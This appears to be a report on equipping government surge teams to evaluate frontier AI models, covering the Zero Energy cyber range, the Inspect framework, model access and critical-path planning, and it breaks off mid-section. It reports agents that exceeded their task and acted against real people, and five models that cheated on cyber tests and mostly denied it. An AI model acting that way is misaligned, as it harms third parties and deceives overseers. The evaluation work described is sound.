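# Preparing Tools, Computing and Model Access for Government Surge Evaluation Teams

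## What surge evaluation teams and AI evaluations are

A surge evaluation team is a group of experts that a government brings in at short notice to find out what a new artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The team works alongside the permanent staff of a public body that tests AI models. It runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Governments mostly want evaluations of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

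Governments need surge evaluation teams when a model turns out to be far more capable than officials expected. Ministers want to know within days or weeks whether it could help someone break into a power company or design a pathogen, and the permanent staff is too small to answer in that time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes the US government's AI security teams as capable but often small and overextended, with most of the relevant expertise in companies, universities and nonprofit organisations. Federal hiring typically takes months, so the institute proposes a reserve corps of experts who already hold security clearances and whom agencies could call up in a crisis.

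A recent British case shows how suddenly the situation can change. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had done so, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes it as saying this happened "the first time we used it". UK AISI already had its staff and equipment in place. The test also includes every part of an evaluation that a surge team would have to run.

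### One evaluation from start to finish

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the agency's draft guidance, divides these evaluations into three stages: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

The first stage starts with a question narrow enough to test, such as "Can this model, without human help, break into a well-defended company network?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" Zero Energy turns this question into a task. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on one computer connected to the company's network, with no login details, and has to take control of the Windows machines in the research department. As proof, it must retrieve the administrator's password hash,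 the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password.

Most evaluations use a set of tasks of varying difficulty. Many of the smaller tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the designer hides a secret string behind a planted security flaw and the model must find it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that UK AISI moved beyond these exercises because they are less complex than real networks and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. The institute began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools. Zero Energy went further than the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, because its designers planted no route to the goal.

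The choice of tasks can decide whether a jump in capability shows up. On short tasks in simulated network attack, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, the two models' results were far apart, as the table below shows. Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict UK AISI's result, because the two evaluators used different targets and Zero Energy lacked some defences that a real hardened network would have.

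Once the testers have a task, they need access to the model. The model usually stays on its developer's computers, and the testers send it text over a network and receive text back. They do not need the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.

A model produces only text, so testers connect it to the network through a harness, which consists of the prompts that set out the task, the tools that turn the model's replies into commands, and the memory management that keeps earlier findings available to it. In the Zero Energy task, the model might write a command to scan the network. The harness runs the command on the starting computer and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. This loop can go on for a long time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words in which models process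 text. An evaluation framework is the software that hands out tasks, runs the model's actions, scores the results and keeps the logs. UK AISI publishes one called Inspect, and AISI's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect* lists support for prompts, tools, long exchanges and grading by another model.

All of this happens inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's actions cannot reach real systems. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. In an earlier cyber evaluation, it had given agents (models that act through tools over many steps) internet access to match what a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber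 evaluations until it had tightened its controls.

A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so testers repeat it. The results below combine run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
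| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time can still pass a single run, so one success is weak evidence of ability. If the runs are independent, a model would need a true success rate of about 78% to have the same 5% chance of passing twelve in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Twelve successes out of twelve are therefore good evidence of a reliable ability under the test conditions.

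Repeating an evaluation cannot correct a fault that all the runs share, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. The router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This gave them a better starting position than the designers intended.

This task is simple to score because the model either produces the right password hash or does not. Other tasks, such as writing a laboratory plan, need a human expert or a second model to grade the answer. Neither kind of score shows how the model reached its answer, so evaluators also read transcripts, which record every message and action in a run. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an agent may book the correct flight and still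 make a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who looks at all the steps would notice. Evaluators also read transcripts to check for cheating. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five did and that most would not admit it when asked.

The last part is the report, in which the team has to tell officials how widely the result applies. UK AISI's caveats included the router fault, the lack of a security team watching the network, a set of Windows protections that was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and software that lacked recent security updates. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, then explained what the finding meant for people outside the field. Its deputy chief technology officer,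 Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

### Low scores and reduced-safeguard versions

A high score shows that the model has the ability, at least in the test setting, if a reading of the transcripts confirms the result. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. It includes wording the prompts, choosing the tools, and deciding how much time and money each run may use.

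The Zero Energy figures show how much can depend on one such setting. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If a hurried team had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures, and ministers would have read about a much weaker model. A harness that loses the model's earlier notes, or a tool that returns garbled output, can also make a model look weaker, and these faults are harder to notice. For this reason UK AISI described its own results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and added that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. Similarly, the zero recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the older model failed where the newer ones succeeded, but it does not establish how much the older model could do with more help.

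Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the rest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests using prompts designed to get around these refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that had only the public versions could therefore get more refusals from the stronger model. If it counted those refusals as failures, it might rank the two models in the wrong order.

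Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a model with some or all of its refusals and filters removed. UK AISI tested all three models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. In the United States, NIST (2026) states that developers frequently supply such versions for government testing. The results show what the model can do, but they do not predict what an ordinary user could get from the public product. To learn that, a team has to attack the safeguards while they are switched on. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators, treats this safeguard testing as separate from evaluating agents, which has its own difficulties in designing the harness and the sandbox.

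### The public bodies that evaluate models

UK AISI is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. It often tests models before their release and works closely with the NCSC. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute to shared technical standards. Its influence depends on the quality of its findings and its links with the rest of government.

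Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it may test models before and after release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to MeriTalk. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on its findings. In one case described in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the model went offline under government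 export controls, yet its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. In November 2026 the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent leader. By then it had also stopped publishing its research, though it still issues draft guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments that same month on how to measure the help that AI gives to people attempting a task.

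CAISI also chairs the main US interagency group of evaluators, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (November 2024) lists the first members. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments joined along with the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members included the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part. Participants contribute specialist knowledge and technical infrastructure, develop new tests, and assess risks jointly. They may also take part in CAISI's evaluations. The taskforce is not a surge team, because its members already work for the government, but outside experts called in to assess a nuclear or biological risk would probably work with them.

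The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, and supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. Unlike the British and American bodies, it can rely on legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may demand information from these developers, evaluate their models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine those that do not comply.

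Before an emergency, whichever of these bodies would call in a surge team can build, pay for, approve and test much of what the team will use. These preparations cover evaluation software, tests, isolated and secure computing, agreed access to new models, and AI assistance for a small staff.

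## Finding the delays that more experts cannot shorten

Some steps in an evaluation take the same time whether five people or fifty are waiting for them. An AI company's lawyers review an access agreement at the company's pace, and an inspector cannot approve a secure room until the builders have finished it. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and adding experts would not have made the model work faster. A government that wants an answer within weeks has to pre-position its equipment and agreements, which means having them built, paid for, approved and tested before an emergency.

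Project managers look for such delays by drawing the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. This chain determines how long the whole project takes, so extra experts bring the end date forward only if they shorten a step on it.

### What the 2025 surge report proposes

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote in 2025 with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, applies much the same reasoning to people. Its authors looked for the fastest ways to bring outside experts into the US government and found three, each of them slow or restricted:

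- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** let universities and nonprofits lend staff to agencies. They usually take three to six months to arrange, and they exclude for-profit companies, where most of the expertise is.
- **Expert and consultant appointments** are open to company employees, but the appointees may not do work that the agency's regular staff already do.
- **Schedule A appointments**, a group of exceptions to competitive hiring, allow a wider range of work. The government must pay the whole salary at its own rates, and hiring typically takes weeks or months.

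Security clearances add to the wait. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence generally takes at least six months and often a year or more. Many company researchers also own shares in their employers, which creates conflicts of interest that they cannot easily resolve for a few weeks of service.

The report makes six recommendations. Agencies should list the AI security experts they already have, write crisis clauses into contracts, speed up clearances, and improve their ability to recruit. Congress should create a new hiring route for company experts or open an existing one to them. The most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of cleared experts who would keep their ordinary jobs, train together perhaps twice a year, and serve the government for up to 130 days a year. The report describes the corps as the only one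 of the six measures that might be enough by itself.

A reserve corps would keep clearances from delaying a surge because its members would be cleared beforehand. The contract proposals also move the slow step to before the surge. Setting up a new framework contract with several suppliers takes several months or more, but an agency can then place an order under it within weeks, or one to two months at most.

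None of the six recommendations from the Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors covers computing, evaluation software or access to models. The report's crisis scenarios assume that these are available. In one, a company's model works out classified details of US satellite coverage from public sources, and the experts examine its weights and logs. In another, hackers publish the weights of a model with strong biological design abilities, and the experts assess the danger, which they could hardly do without computers able to run the model safely. The report notes that setting up accounts, laptops and phones for new arrivals normally takes a few weeks, and mentions in passing that companies might help to build a hardened computer system for crisis response. The gap is a matter of scope, since the report is a study of talent, but a government that carried out all six proposals could still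 have cleared experts with no model to test and no computers to test it on.

### A worked example

The durations below are assumptions chosen to show how the critical path works. The example assumes that the reserve corps exists, so the team's members are already hired and cleared. The team needs a secure facility, access to the model and a set of tests, and work on all three begins on the same day. The remaining steps must be done one after another.

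| Step (assumed days) | Unprepared | Unprepared, with extra experts | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure facility | 60 | 60 | Ready |
| Access to the model | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Building the tests | 40 | 20 | Ready |
| *Longest of these three* | *60* | *60* | *2* |
| Connecting the model | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Test runs | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Analysis | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Report | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **83** | **78** | **13** |

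The extra experts are assumed to halve the time for test building and analysis, which is generous because newcomers also have to learn the system. They save 25 days of work but bring the report forward by only five. The 20 days saved on building tests have no effect because the finished tests then wait for the facility.

Preparation saves 70 days: 58 from having the facility, tests and access agreement in place, and 12 from gains in the later steps. For example, a team that has already rehearsed the connection should lose fewer runs to set-up faults, and working scoring tools should shorten the analysis.

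Suppose ministers need the result within 30 days, the length of the window in US Executive Order 14409. If the clock starts when the government learns of the model, the unprepared team is still waiting for its facility when the 30 days end. If the clock starts when access begins, on day 30, the window closes on day 60, just as the facility opens. The prepared team finishes on day 13 and has time to repeat the whole evaluation.

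The result depends heavily on which step is the longest, as the next table shows. The extra experts again halve test building and analysis.

| Change to the assumptions | Total days | With extra experts | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 78 | 5 |
| No secure facility needed | 63 | 48 | 15 |
| No secure facility or permission needed | 63 | 38 | 25 |
| Secure facility needed, tests take 150 days | 173 | 93 | 80 |

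The claim that extra experts achieve little is therefore strongest when the team must wait for a building or another organisation's consent, and much weaker when the main job is to write new tests. The last row is plausible because UK AISI spent about five months building Zero Energy. In that case, extra experts could save a lot of time if the work divides well among them, though finishing the tests before the emergency would save more.

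Hiring can also be the longest delay. If the government had to hire the experts before the evaluation and this took 90 days, the low end of the usual range, the total in the basic example would rise from 83 to 113 days, even with everything else done in parallel. The reserve corps would remove those 30 days and leave the other 83. For the prepared team, issuing laptops and accounts could take a few weeks, longer than the entire 13-day evaluation, so these have to be ready as well.

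### How long real evaluations have taken

Evaluators seldom publish the dates needed to test this argument properly. The most useful would be when they asked for the model, received it, made their first valid run and reported. The table shows what is known about four evaluations from 2026.

| Evaluation | Start | Published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April; start of access unknown | By 14 April | At most 7 days from announcement |
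| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested in April; exact day unknown | 1 May | At most 30 days from first test |
| UK AISI on a newer version of Mythos Preview | Start of access unknown | 13 May | 36 days from the original announcement |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, using Zero Energy | Start of access unknown | 1 December | Unknown |

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the model was announced on 7 April, and Willison (2026) blogged about the published results on 14 April. A week is very short for this kind of work, but Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI had early access to the model, so the evaluation may have begun weeks before the public knew the model existed. AISI also did not have to build a test suite in April, because it had been running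 cyber tests since 2023 and adding harder ones as models improved. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI put a newer version of the model through the same two simulated networks about a month later.

By contrast, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, a think tank that has costed CAISI's work. CISA employs many security specialists, but they could not examine a model they did not have, and hiring more of them would not have helped. The two bodies have different jobs, so the comparison is little guide to how well either would have tested the model. It does show that a lack of access can delay an agency with plenty of relevant staff.

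DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly the opposite case, because its Chinese developer published the weights and CAISI needed nobody's permission to test it. CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud-based graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. It used the basic agent that comes with Inspect, UK AISI's framework, and followed the developer's recommended settings. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. A serious configuration error would probably have lowered CAISI's score.

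CAISI also had its tests ready. It used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and several came from its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models. It had committed to the set beforehand so that it could not choose tests based on their results.

To turn the nine results into one measure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

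p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task were about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5).

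CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models released about two months before it. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On OTIS-AIME-2025, a mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A team that had only the tests in DeepSeek's report might have finished just as quickly and told ministers that the Chinese model had almost caught up. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where it could compare costs.

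The evaluation had some gaps. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and left one test out of the cost comparison because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. But CAISI had only slightly more than 20 staff when *Building AI Surge Capacity* appeared in 2025. If it was still about that size in April 2026, a small group with tests, software and rented computing produced a useful comparison within a month.

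These intervals are consistent with the critical-path argument but cannot prove it. The table includes no unprepared evaluator, and the unknown start dates could hide some of the longest delays. Permanent bodies also ran all four evaluations, so the results show what equipped staff can do but not how well newcomers would use the same equipment.

### Would a larger permanent team be enough?

One could object that a government with enough permanent evaluators would never need to call in outsiders or keep equipment for them. UK AISI's speed with Mythos supports this view. A permanent institute with over 100 technical staff already had the tests, access and working habits, and produced results within a week of the announcement.

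The United States could move in that direction for a sum that is modest by federal standards. IFP estimates that CAISI has an operating budget of about $15 million and would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. A reduced version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million in the president's budget request for 2027. The government can also draw on specialists in other agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes the TRAINS taskforce as designed for rapid response.

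The Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors reply that hundreds of permanent specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. Rough arithmetic makes this less convincing. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, 200 specialists would cost $70 million a year. At $1 million each, which is nearer to what leading AI companies pay their top researchers, the total would be $200 million. The government could afford either sum if it considered the danger serious enough. Legal limits on federal pay are probably a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The report's better argument is that knowledge of the newest systems stays with the people who work on them every day, so a researcher who leaves a company for a permanent government post starts to fall behind.

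A larger permanent team needs the same equipment as a surge team. IFP's estimate includes computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. If the $84 million consists of staff, overheads, computing and a further 10% for contracts and grants, computing comes to about $5.7 million a year. Permanent evaluators without a secure facility or an access agreement would wait as long for them as a surge team would.

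The objection does affect the order of spending. A government with very few evaluators should probably hire and equip more of them before it builds a large reserve, because permanent staff will use and maintain the equipment all year. It would then need surge experts mainly when several models arrived at once or when a question required rare knowledge. Officials and experts interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity* stressed how few people have world-class expertise in both AI and a second field such as biology. Equipping a few such experts mostly means adding accounts, workstations and computing time to a system permanent staff already run.

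### Can anyone equip for an unknown capability?

A harder objection is that the emergency will concern something nobody expected. A government might spend years preparing hacking tests and then face a model that is unusually good at manipulating people. All nine of CAISI's tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro could have worked perfectly without revealing that ability.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when. It recommends written plans for particular scenarios, agreed signs that would trigger those plans, and regular drills to find weak points. A health ministry can maintain laboratories and train staff before it knows which virus will cause the next pandemic, though it cannot yet make the vaccine.

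Much of an evaluation team's equipment is similarly general. The secure facility, access agreement, computers and evaluation framework serve tests of persuasion as well as hacking, though a biological question may also require a laboratory. In the worked example, suppose everything is ready except the tests, which take the team 40 days to write from scratch. The evaluation then takes 40 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 51 days, compared with 83 for the unprepared team. If extra experts halve the time for writing the tests, it takes 31 days, and if they also halve the analysis, it takes just under 30. Once the fixed delays are gone, the experts' work becomes the critical path, and calling in more of them begins to shorten the evaluation.

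The 40 days may be far too optimistic for a difficult test. After the Mythos evaluation, AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The institute had access, staff and years of experience, but it still had no test to find out. If a new kind of test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, a team with everything else in place would need about 161 days, or 86 if extra experts could halve the building time. For a truly unfamiliar ability, ministers would have to base their first decisions on a quick, partial test.

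## Preparing the evaluation software

A team's evaluation framework largely determines how quickly it can write such a test, and a government can have a framework working long before the emergency. UK AISI released its framework, Inspect, as free open-source software in May 2024, so a government does not have to write one from scratch.

### How Inspect works

The basic unit in Inspect is the task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide describes the dataset as a table of samples. Each sample has an input, which is the question or instruction for the model, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer compares that answer with the target.

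For a quiz, the solver only has to send each question and collect the reply. For an agent, it runs the whole loop of commands and outputs, so the solver and its tools make up most of the harness. The guide includes a small capture-the-flag task, which looks like this in plain pseudocode:

```
TASK find_the_flag
    dataset:  a file of challenges, each with instructions and a hidden flag
    solver:   repeat: model reasons, runs a command, reads the output
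              tools: command line, Python
              stop when the model has found the flag or used 3 attempts
    scorer:   correct if the submitted answer contains the flag
    sandbox:  an isolated container
    limit:    30 messages

RUN find_the_flag WITH model = "developer/new-model"
```

The real version, written in Python, is not much longer. The task does not specify a model, so a team can repeat the test on another model by changing the name in the last line.

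The UK AI Security Institute's *Extensions* lists the other parts that users can also replace with their own, including tools, sandboxes, log storage, connections to models, and approvers, which check a model's commands before they run. A team can write a test on a laptop with a simple container as the sandbox, then move it to a cluster of machines in a secure facility without rewriting the questions or the scoring. Inspect saves a log of each run, and the team can read the transcripts and scores in a viewer.

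Some short lines in a task have a large effect on the result. If a model has a 30% chance of finding the flag in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, allowing three raises its chance to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). A limit of 30 messages is sensible for an easy challenge, but it would stop a model early in a task like Zero Energy. The default for grading is also risky. When a task uses a model to grade written answers, Inspect uses the model under test unless the team names another one, so a newcomer in a hurry could let an unknown model grade its own answers.

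### Connecting an unreleased model

Inspect supports more than 20 model providers. If the new model comes from one of them and uses the same interface as its predecessors, the team may need only the model's name and an access key. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* describes other ways to connect to models that use the same request format as OpenAI's, or that the team can reach through a proxy, a program that translates between formats. One of these options, OpenRouter, is a commercial service that forwards requests to many developers, so it is unlikely to help with a confidential model.

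If none of these works, the team has to write a provider adapter, a small program that translates between Inspect and the developer's system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* explains how. The adapter's main function receives the conversation so far, the list of available tools and the settings. It converts them into the developer's format, sends them, and converts the reply back. The programmer also decides which errors should trigger a retry, how many requests may run at once, how long a reply may be, and whether each new request includes the model's earlier reasoning. A wrong choice on any of these can lower the score without producing an error message.

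The adapter can save the raw request and response in the transcript. The team should switch this on from the start, because otherwise it sees only the translated version and cannot tell a model error from a translation error. A filter can remove material that should not be in the logs.

The team then runs about ten samples, using a simple setting in Inspect, so that it can read all ten transcripts. The score from so few samples means almost nothing. The readers check that commands reach the sandbox, that the output gets back to the model, that replies do not break off halfway, and that the scorer accepts a correct answer in the form this model writes it. They may also notice unexpected refusals, which could mean that the developer has connected the public version instead of the promised reduced-safeguard one. Ten samples will expose a fault that affects every run, but may miss a rarer one.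 A fault that spoils one run in ten has a 35% chance of appearing in none of them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Next, the team reruns a model it has already measured and compares the new scores with the stored ones. A large drop means that something in the software, the tasks or the computers has changed. Institutes already run similar checks. *Inspect Evals*, a September 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, which then managed a large collection of Inspect tests, mentions users who run public benchmarks before a testing exercise to verify that their systems are set up correctly for a new model.

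The fewer the samples, the larger a drop must be to cause alarm. If the old model scored 80% on 200 questions, chance alone could make two such runs differ by up to about 8 percentage points in 95% of cases. For a score of 50% on 40 hacking challenges, the range is about 22 points. (The formula is 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of samples. It overstates the noise somewhat when both runs use the same questions.) A small set of hard challenges can therefore easily miss faults, so a team would do better to check its set-up with a large, cheap set of questions, plus a few agent tasks to check that the tools and sandbox work.

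This comparison can miss a faulty adapter. If the old model comes from another developer, it uses a different adapter, so its scores will look normal even if the new adapter is broken. The team should also run an older model from the same developer through the new adapter, if the developer's system allows it. If no older model is available, the team can try to reproduce a score the developer has published, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

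After these checks, the team starts the full set. It should record the exact version of every piece of software, cap the time and money for each run, and begin with the longest tasks, since a two-day run will hold up the report if it starts last. In the worked example above, a prepared team had one day for the connection. That is realistic if the adapter already exists and the old model's rerun uses short tasks. Governments can write adapters for the main developers in advance and test them on public models.

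### What newcomers have to learn

Inspect's full documentation is about 185,000 tokens long, very roughly the length of a 400-page book. Few people on a surge team need all of it. A biologist who writes questions needs to understand inputs, targets and grading guidance, and to be able to read a transcript in the viewer. An engineer who builds agent tests also needs to know about solvers, tools, sandboxes, limits and error handling. Both need to learn the institute's own arrangements, such as where the logs go and who approves a risky run.

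*Fit testing AI benchmarking* describes how its writer, a newcomer who used to build iPhone software, added an existing test of moral reasoning to the public collection within three weeks, using an AI coding assistant. The maintainers accepted the work. This is a single case, and an expert with colleagues nearby might be faster. Still, three weeks is longer than the 13-day evaluation in the worked example, so experts who are likely to join a surge should learn the framework beforehand.

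A shared framework helps most when the experts already use it in their ordinary jobs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced in November 2024 that it would build all its new evaluations in Inspect. The organisation's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how painful it was to move tests into the frameworks its partners knew best. An Apollo researcher who joined a government team that uses Inspect could bring their tests and start reading other people's on the first day.

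### Who uses Inspect

Apollo decided to switch to Inspect after a three-month trial. It already had its own framework, with which it had run tens of thousands of samples, and it expected the switch to take weeks of work and introduce new bugs. It also worried about losing control over the design and waiting longer for new features. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours, which helped change Apollo's mind.

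UK AISI later quoted Apollo Research as praising "features which would take us months to build ourselves". In the original post, Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to add, such as secure sandboxes for agents. The quotation therefore shows Apollo's confidence in the developers more than the state of the software in 2024. Apollo also found that Inspect could run all of Apollo's existing types of test, which is better evidence for a government choosing a framework.

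METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, also replaced its own software. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the move from Vivaria, which METR built in 2023, to Inspect. The results for 14 models changed somewhat when METR re-estimated them after the move. But METR had also revised the tasks, raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the new software. A government that switches software should rerun its old tests unchanged before revising them.

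There is less evidence that other governments use Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* states that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit, but does not name them. CAISI is the clearest example. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's basic agent. Arcadia Impact also quotes a UK AISI staff member as saying that CAISI built its version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, on the public Inspect code.

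Much of Inspect's value to a new team comes from Inspect Evals, its collection of ready-made tests. The collection held more than 70 evaluations when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) appeared. UK AISI now advertises over 200, while Inspect Evals' *About the Register* lists more than 120 implementations containing more than 200 tasks. They cover hacking, coding, science, mathematics, safeguards and scheming (a model's pursuit of hidden goals). There is also a persuasion test in which one model plays a con artist and tries to talk another into donating money. Fooling another model is weak evidence that a model can fool people, but a team facing an unexpectedly manipulative system could run the test on the first day.

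A secure facility without an internet connection cannot download these tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) describes how to collect the data on a connected machine that runs the same version of the software, then copy it across. The team should do this in advance, since a version mismatch takes longer to fix inside the facility.

A framework also needs other systems around it. In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure it had spent two years building. The Playbook has five layers:

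| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect and the tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes matched to the risk of each test |
| Connect | A controlled link to model providers, with records of use and spending |
| Run | The researchers' machines, data and computing |
| Scale | Enough computing to host the largest models with public weights |

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that other organisations could use these layers as a plan for their own platform, and its guide links to the code where it is public. The guide could save a new institute many design decisions, although it is too recent to have much of a track record. The new institute would still need to obtain the computers, contracts and approvals required for the lower layers.

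Other governments have made testing tools for different purposes. NIST's Dioptra is a test bed for measuring how well machine-learning models withstand attacks, such as tampering with their training data. Singapore's Moonshot combines benchmarks with tools for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). It mainly serves organisations building applications on language models. A surge team might use either to examine a weakness in a deployed system, but Inspect is the more natural choice for long agent tasks. CAISI uses Inspect, although its parent agency, NIST, makes Dioptra.

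Upkeep matters as much as purpose, because an unmaintained framework will soon fail to connect to new models. Inspect is actively maintained. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) dates that version to 26 September, and by 23 November the test collection required version 0.3.285 or later. That is about one release every four days, if every number in between was released. Frequent updates help Inspect work with new models, but any update could change a result. A surge team should keep one tested version ready for emergencies and try out newer ones separately. Before relying on Dioptra, Moonshot or any other tool, a government should check for recent releases and try to connect a current model.

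### How the harness changes the score

Even a well-maintained framework can give very different scores for the same model. A clear example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day.

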